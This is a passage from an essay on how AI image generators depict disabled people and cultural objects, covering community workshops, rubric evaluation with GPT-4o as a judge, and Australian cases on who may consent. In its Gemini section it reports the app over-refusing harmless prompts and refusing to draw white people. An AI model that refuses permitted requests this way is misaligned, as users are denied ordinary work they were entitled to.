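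The guide lowered people's stated willingness to use the stereotyped pictures by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but the AI comments had no significant effect on it. Neither the guide nor the comments significantly changed how well people thought the pictures represented disability.

Participants' explanations suggest why the stereotypes persist. Many wanted the person to "look disabled", and one wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Among the pictures without stereotypes, the lowest-rated showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough.

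Although Johnson and colleagues' participants wanted objects in pictures to be recognizable, recognizability can work against dignity in pictures of people. Each user has a sensible reason to choose the wheelchair, since the audience has to see what the slide is about, but together these choices produce the pattern that the focus groups complained about.

A sad picture is not always demeaning. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder kept generating pictures until one showed the anger and stress she had experienced. The AI feedback classed this as a stereotype of pity, and she disagreed. A participant with chronic fatigue liked a picture of a weary woman at the post office for a similar reason. A generator that made every disabled person look cheerful would misrepresent both participants.

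### True pictures and hopeful ones

Thieme and colleagues started from what communities want to see rather than from bad pictures. They worked for three months with the three disability organizations behind the Community Scorers, one American and two Kenyan. A project lead at each organization began with about ten photographs that represented the community well, then arranged the main themes as if for a magazine. The leads also consulted members and built their libraries of 400 photographs.

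The leads often chose pictures that contradicted a stereotype, such as footballers of short stature in the middle of a game. The Kenyan lead for people with vision impairments couldn't find any picture online that avoided stereotypes. He kept finding pictures of a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. Some men with vision impairments do fit this description, so the objection is to how often the same image recurs.

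He also wanted pictures of assistive devices to show someone's hands on the device and other people nearby. Even an accurate picture of a device alone, such as a braille display, can suggest that the disability is a defect that the device repairs. The disability scholar Ashley Shew calls the underlying belief "technoableism", which *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes as treating the correction or elimination of disability as inherently desirable.

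Accuracy and dignity clashed most directly over what the American lead called "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI pictures should show a future without it. She was open to the idea, but said she would feel validated if some pictures still included the staring, because it is part of her community's experience. Her answer works for a set of pictures, which can include both kinds, but someone who needs a single picture for a poster still has to choose between them.

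In Nairobi, visually impaired people at a workshop worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but recognized that leaving rural people out would be unfair. The project lead proposed asking the rural members. He had assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm, but he met many who did on his visits, and the final library included 13 photographs on farming.

In other cases, a more accurate picture would also have been more dignified. The lead for people of short stature rated a generated classroom scene as bad, partly because the person of short stature looked like a child in a uniform. The stepping stool was also wrong, since the kind people use folds and has a second step, which makes a fall less likely.

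### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app shows what can happen when a developer corrects a pattern without regard to the facts. Early in February 2024, Google added a feature for generating pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that, within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app was apparently refusing to draw white people.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which ran on Imagen 2, to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

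Google was addressing a real problem, since Imagen 2 often produced people of similar skin tone. Varying the people across a set of pictures is a reasonable aim, but Google mistakenly applied it to prompts where the people shown should match the historical record. On such prompts, the error would have raised scores on a measure that rewards variety. The pictures didn't serve the dignity of the people they showed, either. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform makes him look like a willing servant of a racist regime, and viewers who believe it will understand less about whom that regime persecuted.

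Google first turned off the generation of pictures of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new product guidelines, a better launch process, more thorough testing and structural changes, according to Michigan Public (2024). Pictures of people began to return that August with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and "clear product principles". The app still didn't generate pictures of minors or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. The announcement doesn't explain how the generator now distinguishes prompts that need a range of people from those that don't.

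### How the five views handle the conflict

The five views disagree more about single pictures than about sets.

| View | An accurate picture that demeans people | Accurate pictures that mislead as a set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the real object | Correct, whatever people feel about it | Wrong if the shares are false |
| Community members decide | They may choose a different accurate picture | Wrong if it isn't how members want to be seen |
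| No single correct picture | Depends on the viewer and the setting | Show several versions |
| Owners' permission | Wrong without permission, if the subject is restricted | Permission for each picture doesn't fix the set |
| Anyone may depict anything | Allowed, and open to criticism | The company should change its defaults |

A defender of fidelity can object to the hundred sarees without mentioning dignity, because the set misrepresents what women wear. But he has no grounds to object to the tight crop of the stage, which is accurate. The community view is the best way to judge the crop, since a member chose between two true versions. Under that view, members can't replace a true picture with a false one, however flattering, so Gemini's Vikings would also be unacceptable.

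On the interpretive view, the crop could be harmless in the performers' own album and demeaning in a newspaper, and the Pakistani workshop's debate over clean images of the city would have no general answer. Permission is mostly a separate issue from whether a picture demeans. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes how three disability communities wrote licenses to control how others use the photographs in their own collections, but people can consent to a picture that turns out to demean them. People who defend free depiction would let anyone publish the crop and let others object to it.

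The community view seems the most convincing for single pictures, as long as accuracy limits what members can choose. For sets of pictures, fidelity is a better starting point, because a false impression of how people live is a mistake even if nobody minds it. Fidelity needs an exception for prompts like the one about crime, where the available figures may themselves be unfair.

### Whether the purpose settles it

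A picture's purpose almost entirely determines which keyboard it should show. A manual for a QWERTY notetaker has to show a QWERTY keyboard, and a campaign for public spending on braille technology should show a braille one. Purpose also determines how accurate the picture has to be. A snake boat has to be more accurate in a textbook than in a fantasy game.

Knowing what kind of work a picture will appear in does less to settle questions of dignity than questions of accuracy. A textbook chapter on discrimination could reasonably include a photograph of people staring at a woman with dwarfism. In a chapter on careers, the same photograph would make her an object of curiosity when she should appear as an engineer or a teacher. The author therefore has to define the picture's purpose more specifically than "education". Advertisers have more freedom to leave out unpleasant facts, but a charity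 that raises money with pictures of helpless blind children may demean them, even though its cause is good. Westerns show that contempt is still wrong in fiction, even though inaccuracy is acceptable there.

The developer usually doesn't know what a picture is for. "A woman in Kerala" could be a prompt for a geography lesson, a jewelry advertisement or a novel's cover. Pictures also get reused, as when a teacher puts a picture from a game on a slide. The developer could have the generator show a question about purpose when the answer would change the picture, but most prompts will need a default that does little harm in any of these uses.

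### Evidence that would help

These studies mostly record what people think of the pictures. They provide much less evidence of how the pictures affect viewers, although many of the arguments depend on those effects. For example, blind participants thought that the braille keyboard would help their case for public spending. Researchers could test this by showing some voters a picture of a notetaker with a braille keyboard and others a picture of one with a QWERTY keyboard, then asking both groups how much the government should spend. If the answers didn't differ, the participants' preference for the braille keyboard would still matter, but one of the reasons for it would be weaker.

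For the sarees, people in another country could look at twenty pictures from one of the three sets and then answer two questions: how many women in Kerala wear a Kasavu saree on an ordinary day, and how likely is a woman there to work as an engineer? Wrong guesses about the saree would show that the set misleads, and lower guesses about engineers would suggest that it also demeans. The developer would need to survey what women in Kerala actually wear, because the table's figures for the real shares are made up.

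Separation staring is harder to study, because a photograph of it might make viewers ashamed to stare or lead them to think staring is normal. An experiment could at least show which effect is stronger. For the keyboard, the simplest evidence still to collect is the opinion of blind people who use QWERTY notetakers, who might not want their device left out of the pictures.

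## Who may speak for a community

Several kinds of people could claim a say in how a notetaker for blind people is depicted. The blind people in the workshops preferred the braille keyboard, but blind people who type on QWERTY notetakers may want their device in the pictures. A developer who promises to follow the blind community's wishes would then have to decide which blind people to follow.

| Who | Their claim | A reason for doubt |
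|---|---|---|
| Users | They know how the object works and live with its reputation | They may know only their own version of it |
| Makers | They know what goes into it and why | They may know less about how it is used or seen |
| Elders or custodians | Their people's own law gives them authority over it | Outsiders can't easily tell who holds that authority |
| Scholars and museums | Their records go back further than anyone's memory | They answer to their profession, not to the community |
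| States | They act for everyone who lives there, at least on paper | They may be promoting tourism or the majority's culture |
| Diaspora | They meet strangers' stereotypes every day | Their idea of home may be out of date |
| Whoever answers a survey | They are willing and easy to find | Nobody chose them |

Claims to speak for a community mostly concern different questions. A drum maker is a good authority on how the drum's straps run, but has no special standing to decide whether a tourism poster should show the drum in a temple or a concert hall. Someone of Japanese descent who grew up in Boston hearing jokes about geishas may object to a picture that a woman in Osaka finds harmless, and each knows something about the picture's effects that the other doesn't.

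The state's claim to speak for a community can be very weak. Gray (2016) describes how the Reserve Bank of Australia put a design by the Aboriginal artist David Malangi on the one-dollar note and forgot who he was. In 1963, Malangi was legally a ward, like most Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory, and couldn't buy or sell goods worth more than ten pounds without an official's consent. The government's Director of Welfare, Harry Giese, owned the copyright in Malangi's work as his trustee, so if the bank had asked the legal owner for permission, it would have asked Giese rather than Malangi.

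In research, recruitment often determines who speaks for a community. For the Indian workshops, Johnson and colleagues circulated a survey through their own contacts on X and WhatsApp. Participants reported their own familiarity with the objects, and they had to speak English, live in India and have spent several years in Kerala or Tamil Nadu. These requirements excluded people from Kerala who work in the Gulf, and probably many of the people who build the boats and drums.

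For *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues recruited more widely, with flyers around New York City and advertisements on Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram. They invited all 57 people who filled in the screening survey, and 23 came. Seventeen of the 23 were aged 25 to 34, and about half used AI in their jobs. The group also leaned liberal, which matters because the workshops were about "erasure", roughly speech that disempowers groups by denying their existence or their differences.

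### How often members disagree

Johnson and colleagues counted a workshop picture as contested if participants disagreed about whether it was appropriate. Overall, 33% of the pictures were contested, but the share varied a lot by object.

| Object | People or pairs | Pictures | Contested | Accepted by a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallanguzhi board | 4 | 16 | 63% | 31% |
| Braille notetaker | up to 6 pairs | 10 | 40% | 30% |
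| Guide cane | up to 7 pairs | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 16 | 25% | 12% |
| Kasavu saree | 4 | 16 | 25% | 50% |
| Chundan Vallam | 4 | 16 | 13% | 25% |

Larger groups will look more divided even if their members are no more quarrelsome. If each of n people accepts a picture with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a split = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently gives the more common answer with probability p = 0.9, four people will disagree on about 34% of pictures and seven people on about 52%. The boat and the board game each had four raters, so the number of raters doesn't skew the comparison between them. Raters may disagree more about the game because families play it at home, on boards that vary in shape and number of pits, whereas the boats race in public.

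The researchers counted the middle rating on the Indian participants' three-point scale, "needs improvement", as acceptance. A picture that one person thought was perfect and another wanted changed therefore didn't count as contested, so the figures for the Indian objects understate the disagreement.

The researchers also counted ties as rejections. A majority of participants accepted five of the sixteen Pallanguzhi pictures, and participants split on ten others. If ties had counted as acceptances, the number accepted could have been from five to fifteen, depending on how many of the ten splits were even.

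The study of five African communities, *Toward Cultural Alignment*, measured agreement on a finer scale. Its 19 representatives scored AI-generated stories about living with diabetes, each with four pictures, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

agreement = variation between stories ÷ (variation between stories + disagreement between raters).

The result was 0.81 for the Hausa of northern Nigeria and 0.60 to 0.63 for the Luo, Kikuyu and AmaXhosa. It was only 0.33 for the Xichangana group in Mozambique, although its members agreed that nearly all the stories were bad, with an average score of 24.5. They differed over which stories were slightly less bad.

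Suppose disagreement between raters is 40 in each of two communities, but variation between stories is 170 in one and 20 in the other. The formula then gives agreement of 0.81 and 0.33, although the raters disagree equally in both. A developer who saw only the 0.33 might conclude that the community had no clear opinion, when it actually thought the stories weren't good enough.

### Five people and four canes

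Suppose five people rate four pictures of guide canes on the three-point scale. A developer could combine their ratings in several ways:

- Under the lenient majority rule, which Johnson and colleagues used, a picture passes if at least three people say that it can be shown or needs improvement.
- Under a strict majority rule, at least three people have to say that it can be shown.
- Under unanimity, all five have to say that it can be shown.
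- Under a veto, a picture passes unless somebody says that it cannot be shown.

| Picture | Can be shown | Needs improvement | Cannot be shown | Lenient majority | Strict majority | Unanimity | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

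All four pictures pass under the lenient majority rule, including D, which nobody thought was fit to show unchanged. Only A passes under unanimity. The strict majority and the veto each pass two pictures, but they disagree about B, which one person can't accept, and C, which nearly everyone finds mediocre. A developer who looked only at the totals would miss this difference.

A veto protects anyone who objects to a picture, but it works only in small groups. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, there is a 77% chance that nobody in a group of five objects, but only an 8% chance in a group of fifty. A veto therefore needs limits on who holds it or on the grounds for using it. It is better suited to complaints that a picture demeans someone or reveals a secret than to complaints about the color of a handle.

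None of these rules is suitable for plain facts, such as whether the braille in a picture is readable.

### Red tape and the minority within a minority

The guide cane rubric doesn't mention red tape, the frequent sign of a deaf-blind user, because participants disagreed about it.

A picture can't fail because of a feature that no criterion mentions, so leaving red tape out of the rubric in effect favors the people who accept it on a guide cane. That seems right for a general request, since some guide canes have the tape and others don't. Requiring the tape would be worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for the cane, it included a "distinctive red band", so pictures of the plain white canes that many blind people carry would have failed.

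But a deaf-blind person could still lose out in two ways. If a generator never draws a cane with red tape, every picture can pass, and the scores won't show that deaf-blind people's canes are missing. If it does draw one, a rater may mistake the tape for decoration and fail the picture, because the rubric rejects "decorative striped patterns (candy canes)". One of the workshop pictures showed a white cane with four wide bands of red tape arranged like stripes. A rater who didn't know that red tape can signal a deaf-blind user could take it for a candy cane.

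Picture B shows why a vote wouldn't help. Suppose the prompt was for a deaf-blind person's cane and the generator drew a plain white one. Four blind people who can hear might see nothing wrong with it, while the one deaf-blind person in the group points out that the tape is missing. Under either majority rule, she loses four to one on the question she knows most about. Adding more blind people would probably leave her even more outnumbered.

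A better rubric would make the tape optional on a guide cane but require it, or whatever marking deaf-blind people choose, when the prompt mentions a deaf-blind user. It also wouldn't count the tape as decoration. Deaf-blind people should write that criterion, since the others have little stake in it. The published table of participants lists ages, locations and the objects each pair discussed, but not whether anyone was deaf-blind, so readers can't tell whether the people most affected took part in the disagreement.

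### Makers and players of the mridangam

The mridangam is a harder case, because its makers and players belong largely to different castes. In *Sebastian and Sons* (2020), the South Indian classical singer T. M. Krishna tells the history of the drum's makers. Many are Dalits, members of castes long treated as untouchable, and several of the leading families are Christian. The best-known players have mostly been Brahmins, the caste traditionally at the top of the hierarchy.

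The drumheads are made with hide from cows, goats and buffaloes. Many Hindus regard the cow as sacred, and many upper-caste people have considered work with hides polluting. Krishna argues that these beliefs have let musicians depend on the makers' skill while keeping their distance from the work, and that musicians get credit for improvements the makers helped to invent. The subject is still sensitive. Kalakshetra, an arts institution in Chennai under India's Ministry of Culture, withdrew permission to hold the book's launch in its hall after a newspaper published an extract.

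The Tamil Nadu residents who helped write the drum rubric didn't avoid the subject, since it says that the heads must be of "goat, cow or buffalo skin". But a viewer usually can't tell one hide from another in a picture, so this criterion does little to acknowledge the makers. A picture can show whether the drum is on a concert stage or in a workshop where someone is scraping a hide beside it. If a generator always placed the drum on a stage, every picture could pass the rubric without any of them showing the makers.

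Makers and players therefore have different kinds of authority. A maker is the better judge of how the heads and straps fit together, and a player can say whether the drum is in position for a performance. Neither group should be able to exclude the other from the pictures. A Brahmin player may prefer not to see the hide, and a maker may want people to know who built the drum. Both are preferences about how others see the drum, but the maker has more to lose from being left out.

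Participants in the New York workshops described a similar wrong. One said that companies had packaged mahjong for white buyers and sold it as an original creation, although Chinese people had long played it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the definition of erasure they were testing didn't fully cover such cases, and they proposed expanding it to include the failure to recognize a group's cultural contributions.

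### Alcoff on speaking for others

Krishna is a Brahmin and a singer, so he speaks for others when he writes about Dalit drum makers. In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff examined when this is acceptable. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were crowding out their own, and she agreed.

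Alcoff's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A speaker's social position affects what listeners take her words to mean and whether they believe them.
2. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they can therefore strengthen the imbalance between them, even if they mean well and get the facts right.
3. But if everyone spoke only for themselves, some wrongs would go unmentioned, because the people who suffer them can't always get a hearing.
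4. Nobody can speak purely for herself anyway, since what she says about her own life affects how listeners see people like her.
5. So speaking for others is sometimes justified, but the speaker has to examine it each time.

She suggests that speakers ask why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whom they are accountable to and what effects their words will probably have. Krishna does fairly well by these tests, because he interviewed makers, named them in the book and used his fame to bring them attention they weren't getting. He would do worse if publishers then stopped looking for books by makers.

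The fourth step also applies to members. When a blind participant says that a notetaker should have a braille keyboard, she speaks for blind people who use QWERTY, whether or not she means to. Being a member gives her relevant experience, but it doesn't make her accountable to other blind people.

Accountability is harder to establish for an image generator, which has no social position of its own. Participants in the New York workshops disagreed about who is speaking when AI produces something harmful. One said the output reflects society. Another argued that when Google writes an AI summary, it is responsible for the content in a way that it wasn't when it listed other people's web pages. The second view seems better for pictures too, since the company behind an image generator chose the training data and can change the defaults.

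### Two Australian cases on authority to consent

Sometimes a community's own law determines who may speak, but even then an outsider can ask the wrong person. Terry Yumbulul, an artist of the Galpu clan in northern Australia, made a Morning Star pole, a ceremonial object for funerals. According to AustLII's *Copyright and other protections*, his clan membership gave him the authority to make it, and its sale to the Australian Museum was permissible because displaying it would teach the public about Aboriginal culture. He then licensed the reproduction rights to an agency, which let the Reserve Bank depict the pole on a ten-dollar note for the 1988 bicentennial.

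Yumbulul's community severely criticized him for exceeding his authority. He went to court over the license and lost in 1991. He had made the work, belonged to the clan and owned the copyright, so an outsider could hardly have found a better person to ask, but he lacked the authority under customary law to allow its use on a banknote.

*Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998) shows in more detail how such authority can work. John Bulun Bulun, a senior man of the Ganalbingu people in Arnhem Land, had painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole sacred to his people. A textile company imported about 7,600 meters of fabric that copied much of the painting, and sold more than half of it before he sued. The company admitted infringing Bulun Bulun's copyright, but George Milpurrurru, who had been part of the carpets case, continued the lawsuit on behalf of the Ganalbingu. He wanted the Federal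 Court of Australia to recognize that they had rights in the painting too.

The witnesses described a system with several roles. Magpie geese were common throughout the area, but according to *Meeting at the waterhole*, an account by the artist's barrister, Bulun Bulun was the only artist in central Arnhem Land with the authority to paint them. A survey of local people would almost certainly have missed him. Djardie Ashley, not Bulun Bulun, was the right person to do most of the talking. Ashley was his *djungayi*, a kind of manager or policeman who makes sure the owners treat the land and its paintings according to custom. The group with an interest in the painting also extended beyond the Ganalbingu to the children of Ganalbingu women.

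The use determined whose consent the artist needed. Bulun Bulun explained that he probably wouldn't have to consult the other owners before letting a publisher print the painting in an art book. But before licensing it for mass production, he would have to consult widely and reach "total consensus" among the traditional owners. Requiring unanimity only for major uses, as the Ganalbingu do, is more sensible than applying one rule to everything. An image generator that can produce endless variations of the painting is probably closer to mass production than to printing in an art book.

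The judge, John von Doussa, ruled that the Ganalbingu did not own the copyright, because Australian law gives it to the author and nobody else had helped to paint the picture. But he held that Bulun Bulun owed his people a fiduciary duty, like the one a director owes to a company. Bulun Bulun could sell the painting and keep the money, but he couldn't exploit it against Ganalbingu law, and he had to act against people who copied it. If he failed to act, the clan could go to court. Since Bulun Bulun had already sued successfully, von Doussa dismissed Milpurrurru's claim.

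The result helps a clan whose artist takes no action over a copy, but it helps less when the artist himself has signed a license, because the clan's main claim is then against him. A developer with a valid signature could therefore be legally safe and still have asked the wrong person, as the Reserve Bank did with the pole. The developer should find out who else has to agree before asking for the signature.

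### Arnstein's ladder

Choosing the right people achieves little if they can't change the outcome. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programs, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. She called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The examples in the table apply her rungs to a rubric for the snake boat.

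| Rung | What a company might do with Kerala residents |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Pay for a test that residents own and run |
| 7. Delegated power | Give residents the deciding vote on the rubric |
| 6. Partnership | Agree to use only a rubric that both sides accept |
| 5. Placation | Give a few chosen residents seats on a panel that can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Ask residents what they think, then decide alone |
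| 3. Informing | Tell residents what the rubric says |
| 2. Therapy | Hold sessions to cure residents of their complaints |
| 1. Manipulation | Have a residents' board approve a finished rubric for publicity |

Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation and warn that this approach can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay people too little. The seventeen Indian participants received a total of 8,500 rupees, roughly the £75 that a single UK participant received, even though the Indian sessions were longer.

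The New York workshops were also consultation. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to test a definition that other researchers had written, but did not give them full authority over it. One of the researchers had also helped to write the definition. She did not code the participants' comments, but she checked whether apparent gaps in the definition were real or only misunderstandings. This was a sensible way to avoid errors, but it let her help judge criticisms of her own work.

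Starting from a draft also affects what people say. The definition came with twelve patterns of speech, such as denying that a group exists. Participants gave no examples of six of them on their own, but agreed that those counted too when they saw the list. The researchers noticed that people tended to say the definition looked reasonable, and they advise facilitators to ask explicitly what is missing. This is a reason for caution about Johnson and colleagues' suggestion to save time by having communities correct a rubric that an AI model has drafted. Blind people would probably notice if the draft required a red band, but they might not notice if it asked for a comfortable handle without saying that the handle must be straight.

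The ladder measures how much power participants have, but it does not ensure that they are the right participants. Arnstein pointed out that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group. Kerala residents could have complete control of the snake boat rubric and still leave out the rowers, and a blind people's organization could outvote its deaf-blind members every year.

### What the remedies would cost

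In deliberation, people with different opinions discuss them before a standard is set. In the African study, each community held three sessions of about two hours, including one on stories that its members had scored differently. Members explained their reasons and could keep or change their views. If everyone attended, this took about 23 hours of participants' time per community. At the rate paid in New York, $75 for two hours, that would cost roughly $860 per community, or $860,000 for a thousand communities.

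A large AI company could afford that, but it doesn't include the two or three researchers at each session, the translators, or the sixty stories that each representative rated beforehand, twenty of them for practice. Finding good facilitators in a thousand communities would probably be harder than paying the participants. The results also wouldn't represent everyone. All the representatives were aged 18 to 44, so probably few were elders, and the researchers say that the 19 don't cover the full range of views in their communities.

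Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, for example because a drum maker doesn't want to contradict a famous player. Johnson and colleagues mention the Delphi technique as an alternative. In a typical version, people answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This is cheaper than discussion and reduces the pressure to defer, but people can't question one another.

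Keeping several rubrics avoids forcing people to agree on one. A developer could score the same images of canes against a general rubric and one written by deaf-blind people, and report both results. If a generator drew only plain white canes when asked for a deaf-blind person's cane, the images might score 100% on the general rubric and 0% on the other. An average of 50% would hide the problem, so the developer would have to do without a single number.

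The number of possible rubrics also grows quickly with the number of disputed features. If a rubric may or may not require each feature, three features allow 2³ = 8 rubrics and ten allow 1,024. Somebody has to decide which ones to use, which again raises the question of who may speak for the community. A reasonable rule is to add a rubric only when an identifiable group uses a different version of the object or when the pictures pose a different risk to that group. Deaf-blind cane users clearly qualify under this rule, but a disagreement between two people about the best shade of gold for a saree's border doesn't justify a new rubric.

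A standing body is a permanent organization that a developer can consult repeatedly and that members can hold to account. Unlike a one-off workshop, it can also look after material that shouldn't be public. In *Sampi v State of Western Australia (No 5)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia changed its suppression orders so that a registered native title body, which manages land rights on behalf of the people who hold them, could access and control evidence restricted by gender. A similar body could tell a developer to avoid a design without explaining to the public what the design means.

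Such bodies need staff, premises and rules for choosing their leaders, even in years when no developer contacts them. They can also fail, as happened in *Malone v B&M Aboriginal Corporation (In Administration)* (2025), a Federal Court of Australia case about an organization set up to receive a petroleum company's payments for the families in a native title claim. The organization went into liquidation, and the company had to ask a court who should get the money. The same thing could happen if an AI company paid a single organization for the right to depict a people's designs, and families who disagreed with the organization's leaders might have nobody else to turn to.

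A standing body is therefore worth the expense mainly for restricted designs and for communities that already have an organization they trust. For a guide cane or a board game, a few paid discussions every year or two would probably be enough, as long as the organizers seek out people whom a general invitation tends to miss.

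## Whether a checklist applied by a machine can measure appropriateness

A few paid discussions can produce a rubric for guide canes, but somebody then has to apply it. The six rubrics that Johnson and colleagues wrote with communities have 48 criteria, and checking fifty pictures of each object took 2,400 yes/no judgments. The same procedure for a thousand communities with two objects each would take about 800,000 judgments. At ten seconds each, that is roughly 2,200 hours, or a little over a year's full-time work, and a developer would have to repeat it every few months as new generators come out. A large company could pay for the hours, but it would find it harder to recruit people who know the two thousand objects and are available for every release.

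Developers also want scores while they are building a model. For *Fanar 2.0*, an Arabic AI system, the team wrote 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Islamic and Arabic subjects. A Gemini model scores each picture from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, including clothing and modesty. Testing each version of the generator therefore takes 12,000 scores, and the team wants them quickly and cheaply enough to run many experiments.

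Johnson and colleagues tested whether their rubrics match what participants think, whether an AI model could have written the rubrics, and whether a model can apply them.

### Checking the rubrics against participants

The researchers applied the rubrics by hand to the 84 workshop pictures and compared the results with the participants' majority verdicts. The results matched the verdicts on 71 pictures, or 85%. But participants had rejected 60 of the 84, so rejecting every picture would have matched their verdicts on 60. These counts follow from the published percentages.

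| Object | Pictures | Participants accepted | Rubric accepted | Agreement | Agreement if everything is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 10 | 2 | 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Braille notetaker | 10 | 3 | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Pallanguzhi board | 16 | 5 | 4 | 81% | 69% |
| Mridangam | 16 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Kasavu saree | 16 | 8 | 5 | 81% | 50% |
| Chundan Vallam | 16 | 4 | 1 | 81% | 75% |

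The drum rubric scored 88% by rejecting all sixteen drums. The other five rubrics scored higher than they would have by rejecting everything, most clearly the one for the saree.

The rubrics matched participants' judgments much better for rejected pictures than for accepted ones. They passed only 2 of the 60 pictures that participants rejected, but also only 13 of the 24 that participants accepted. Part of this gap arises because "needs improvement" counted as acceptance for the Indian objects, and a picture that needs improvement will often fail a criterion. For the two British objects, which had no middle rating, the rubrics passed four of the five accepted pictures.

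The more serious weakness is that the rubrics came out of discussions of these same pictures. If participants rejected a cane because of its hooked handle, the rubric gained a rule against hooked handles, and the same cane then failed that rule. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this. A proper test would show new pictures to new people, and the agreement would probably be lower.

### Rubrics written by an AI model

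A developer could skip the workshops if an AI model could write the rubrics. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most important visual characteristics of each object, and it returned five to seven criteria for each. The lead researcher then reviewed these with team members from each community.

The saree rubric was nearly right. It specified a white or cream cloth, a gold border and a traditional drape, but it allowed silk, and participants insisted on cotton. One of its five criteria, that the presentation should respect "cultural context and dignity", only restates the question the rubric was meant to answer.

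The notetaker rubric required a screen "for visual feedback", but a screen is no use to a blind user and makes the device look more like the laptops that the community's rubric rejects. The mridangam rubric left out the black disc that gives the drum its notes.

All six community rubrics list other objects that a generator might draw by mistake, such as walking sticks, laptops, dragon boats and tablecloths, but none of GPT-4o's rubrics do. An image of a dhol, another South Asian drum with a barrel-shaped body and two heads, might well pass GPT-4o's rubric for a mridangam.

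The comparison treats the community rubrics as correct, which can hide errors in them. GPT-4o put the snake boat's pointed end at the prow, as Kerala Tourism does. The community rubric puts a pointed tip at the stern, probably by mistake, and the researchers marked GPT-4o down for omitting that detail. A machine-written rubric may therefore be more useful as a second opinion than as a draft, because people can check the specific points where the two rubrics disagree.

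Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, used a newer model, OpenAI's o3, to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, two concepts unrelated to images. In one method, o3 wrote the definition directly. In the other, copies of the model divided the work. One gathered literature, several played experts who proposed examples in rounds, and others drafted the definition and criticized the drafts.

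One human expert per concept spent about 15 hours rating the results from 1 to 5. For hate-based rhetoric, both methods scored 1 for clarity, as did a definition extracted from a published paper. For empathy, the direct method scored 4 for clarity and the elaborate one scored 1. The elaborate method's main advantage was its record of where each part of the definition came from.

The most common fault was inconsistency. One definition listed the characteristics that make a group protected, then left some of them out of the categories meant to cover them. The two experts were co-authors, so their scores are only a rough guide. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the definitions lead to better measurements.

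They say that simulated experts can't replace affected communities. A simulated drummer, for example, can draw only on what the model has learned, so if that doesn't include the disc on the mridangam's drumhead, further rounds of discussion won't add it.

Even so, a flawed definition may be better than what many developers use now. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* has a model rate pictures from 1 to 5, where 5 means "Exactly as expected for this country", without specifying whose expectations count or what they are. Johnson and colleagues suggest having community members review a machine-written rubric and holding full workshops where it proves badly wrong. That approach would have put more effort into the notetaker and less into the saree.

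### A model judge and a judge that always says no

For the third test, GPT-4o received each of the 300 generated pictures with the community's rubric and answered yes or no to every criterion. The researchers averaged five runs and compared the results with the judgments of the researcher who led the work on that rubric. The final verdicts matched for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object.

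Most of the pictures were bad, however, so a judge that always answered "inappropriate" would also have scored well. The table includes this imaginary judge and a second person from the research team, who applied the written rubric without having met the participants.

| Object | GPT-4o | Always "inappropriate" | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 82% | 92% | 88% |
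| Pallanguzhi board | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Mridangam | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The judge that never looks at the pictures equals or beats GPT-4o on five of the six objects, all but the guide cane. Over all 300 pictures, it scores 85% and GPT-4o scores 83%. It also beats the second person on the notetaker and nearly matches them on the guide cane, so raw agreement is a poor test of both people and machines.

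Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, compares agreement with what chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave its usual share of passes at random, so a judge that always says no scores 0. GPT-4o's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.67 for the cane, 0.57 for the saree, 0.40 for the drum, 0.27 for the notetaker, 0.14 for the board game and 0 for the boat. The correction makes a similar difference in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a general test of AI output, where a Gemini judge agreed with people on 70.8% of items but scored 0.41 on a closely related scale.

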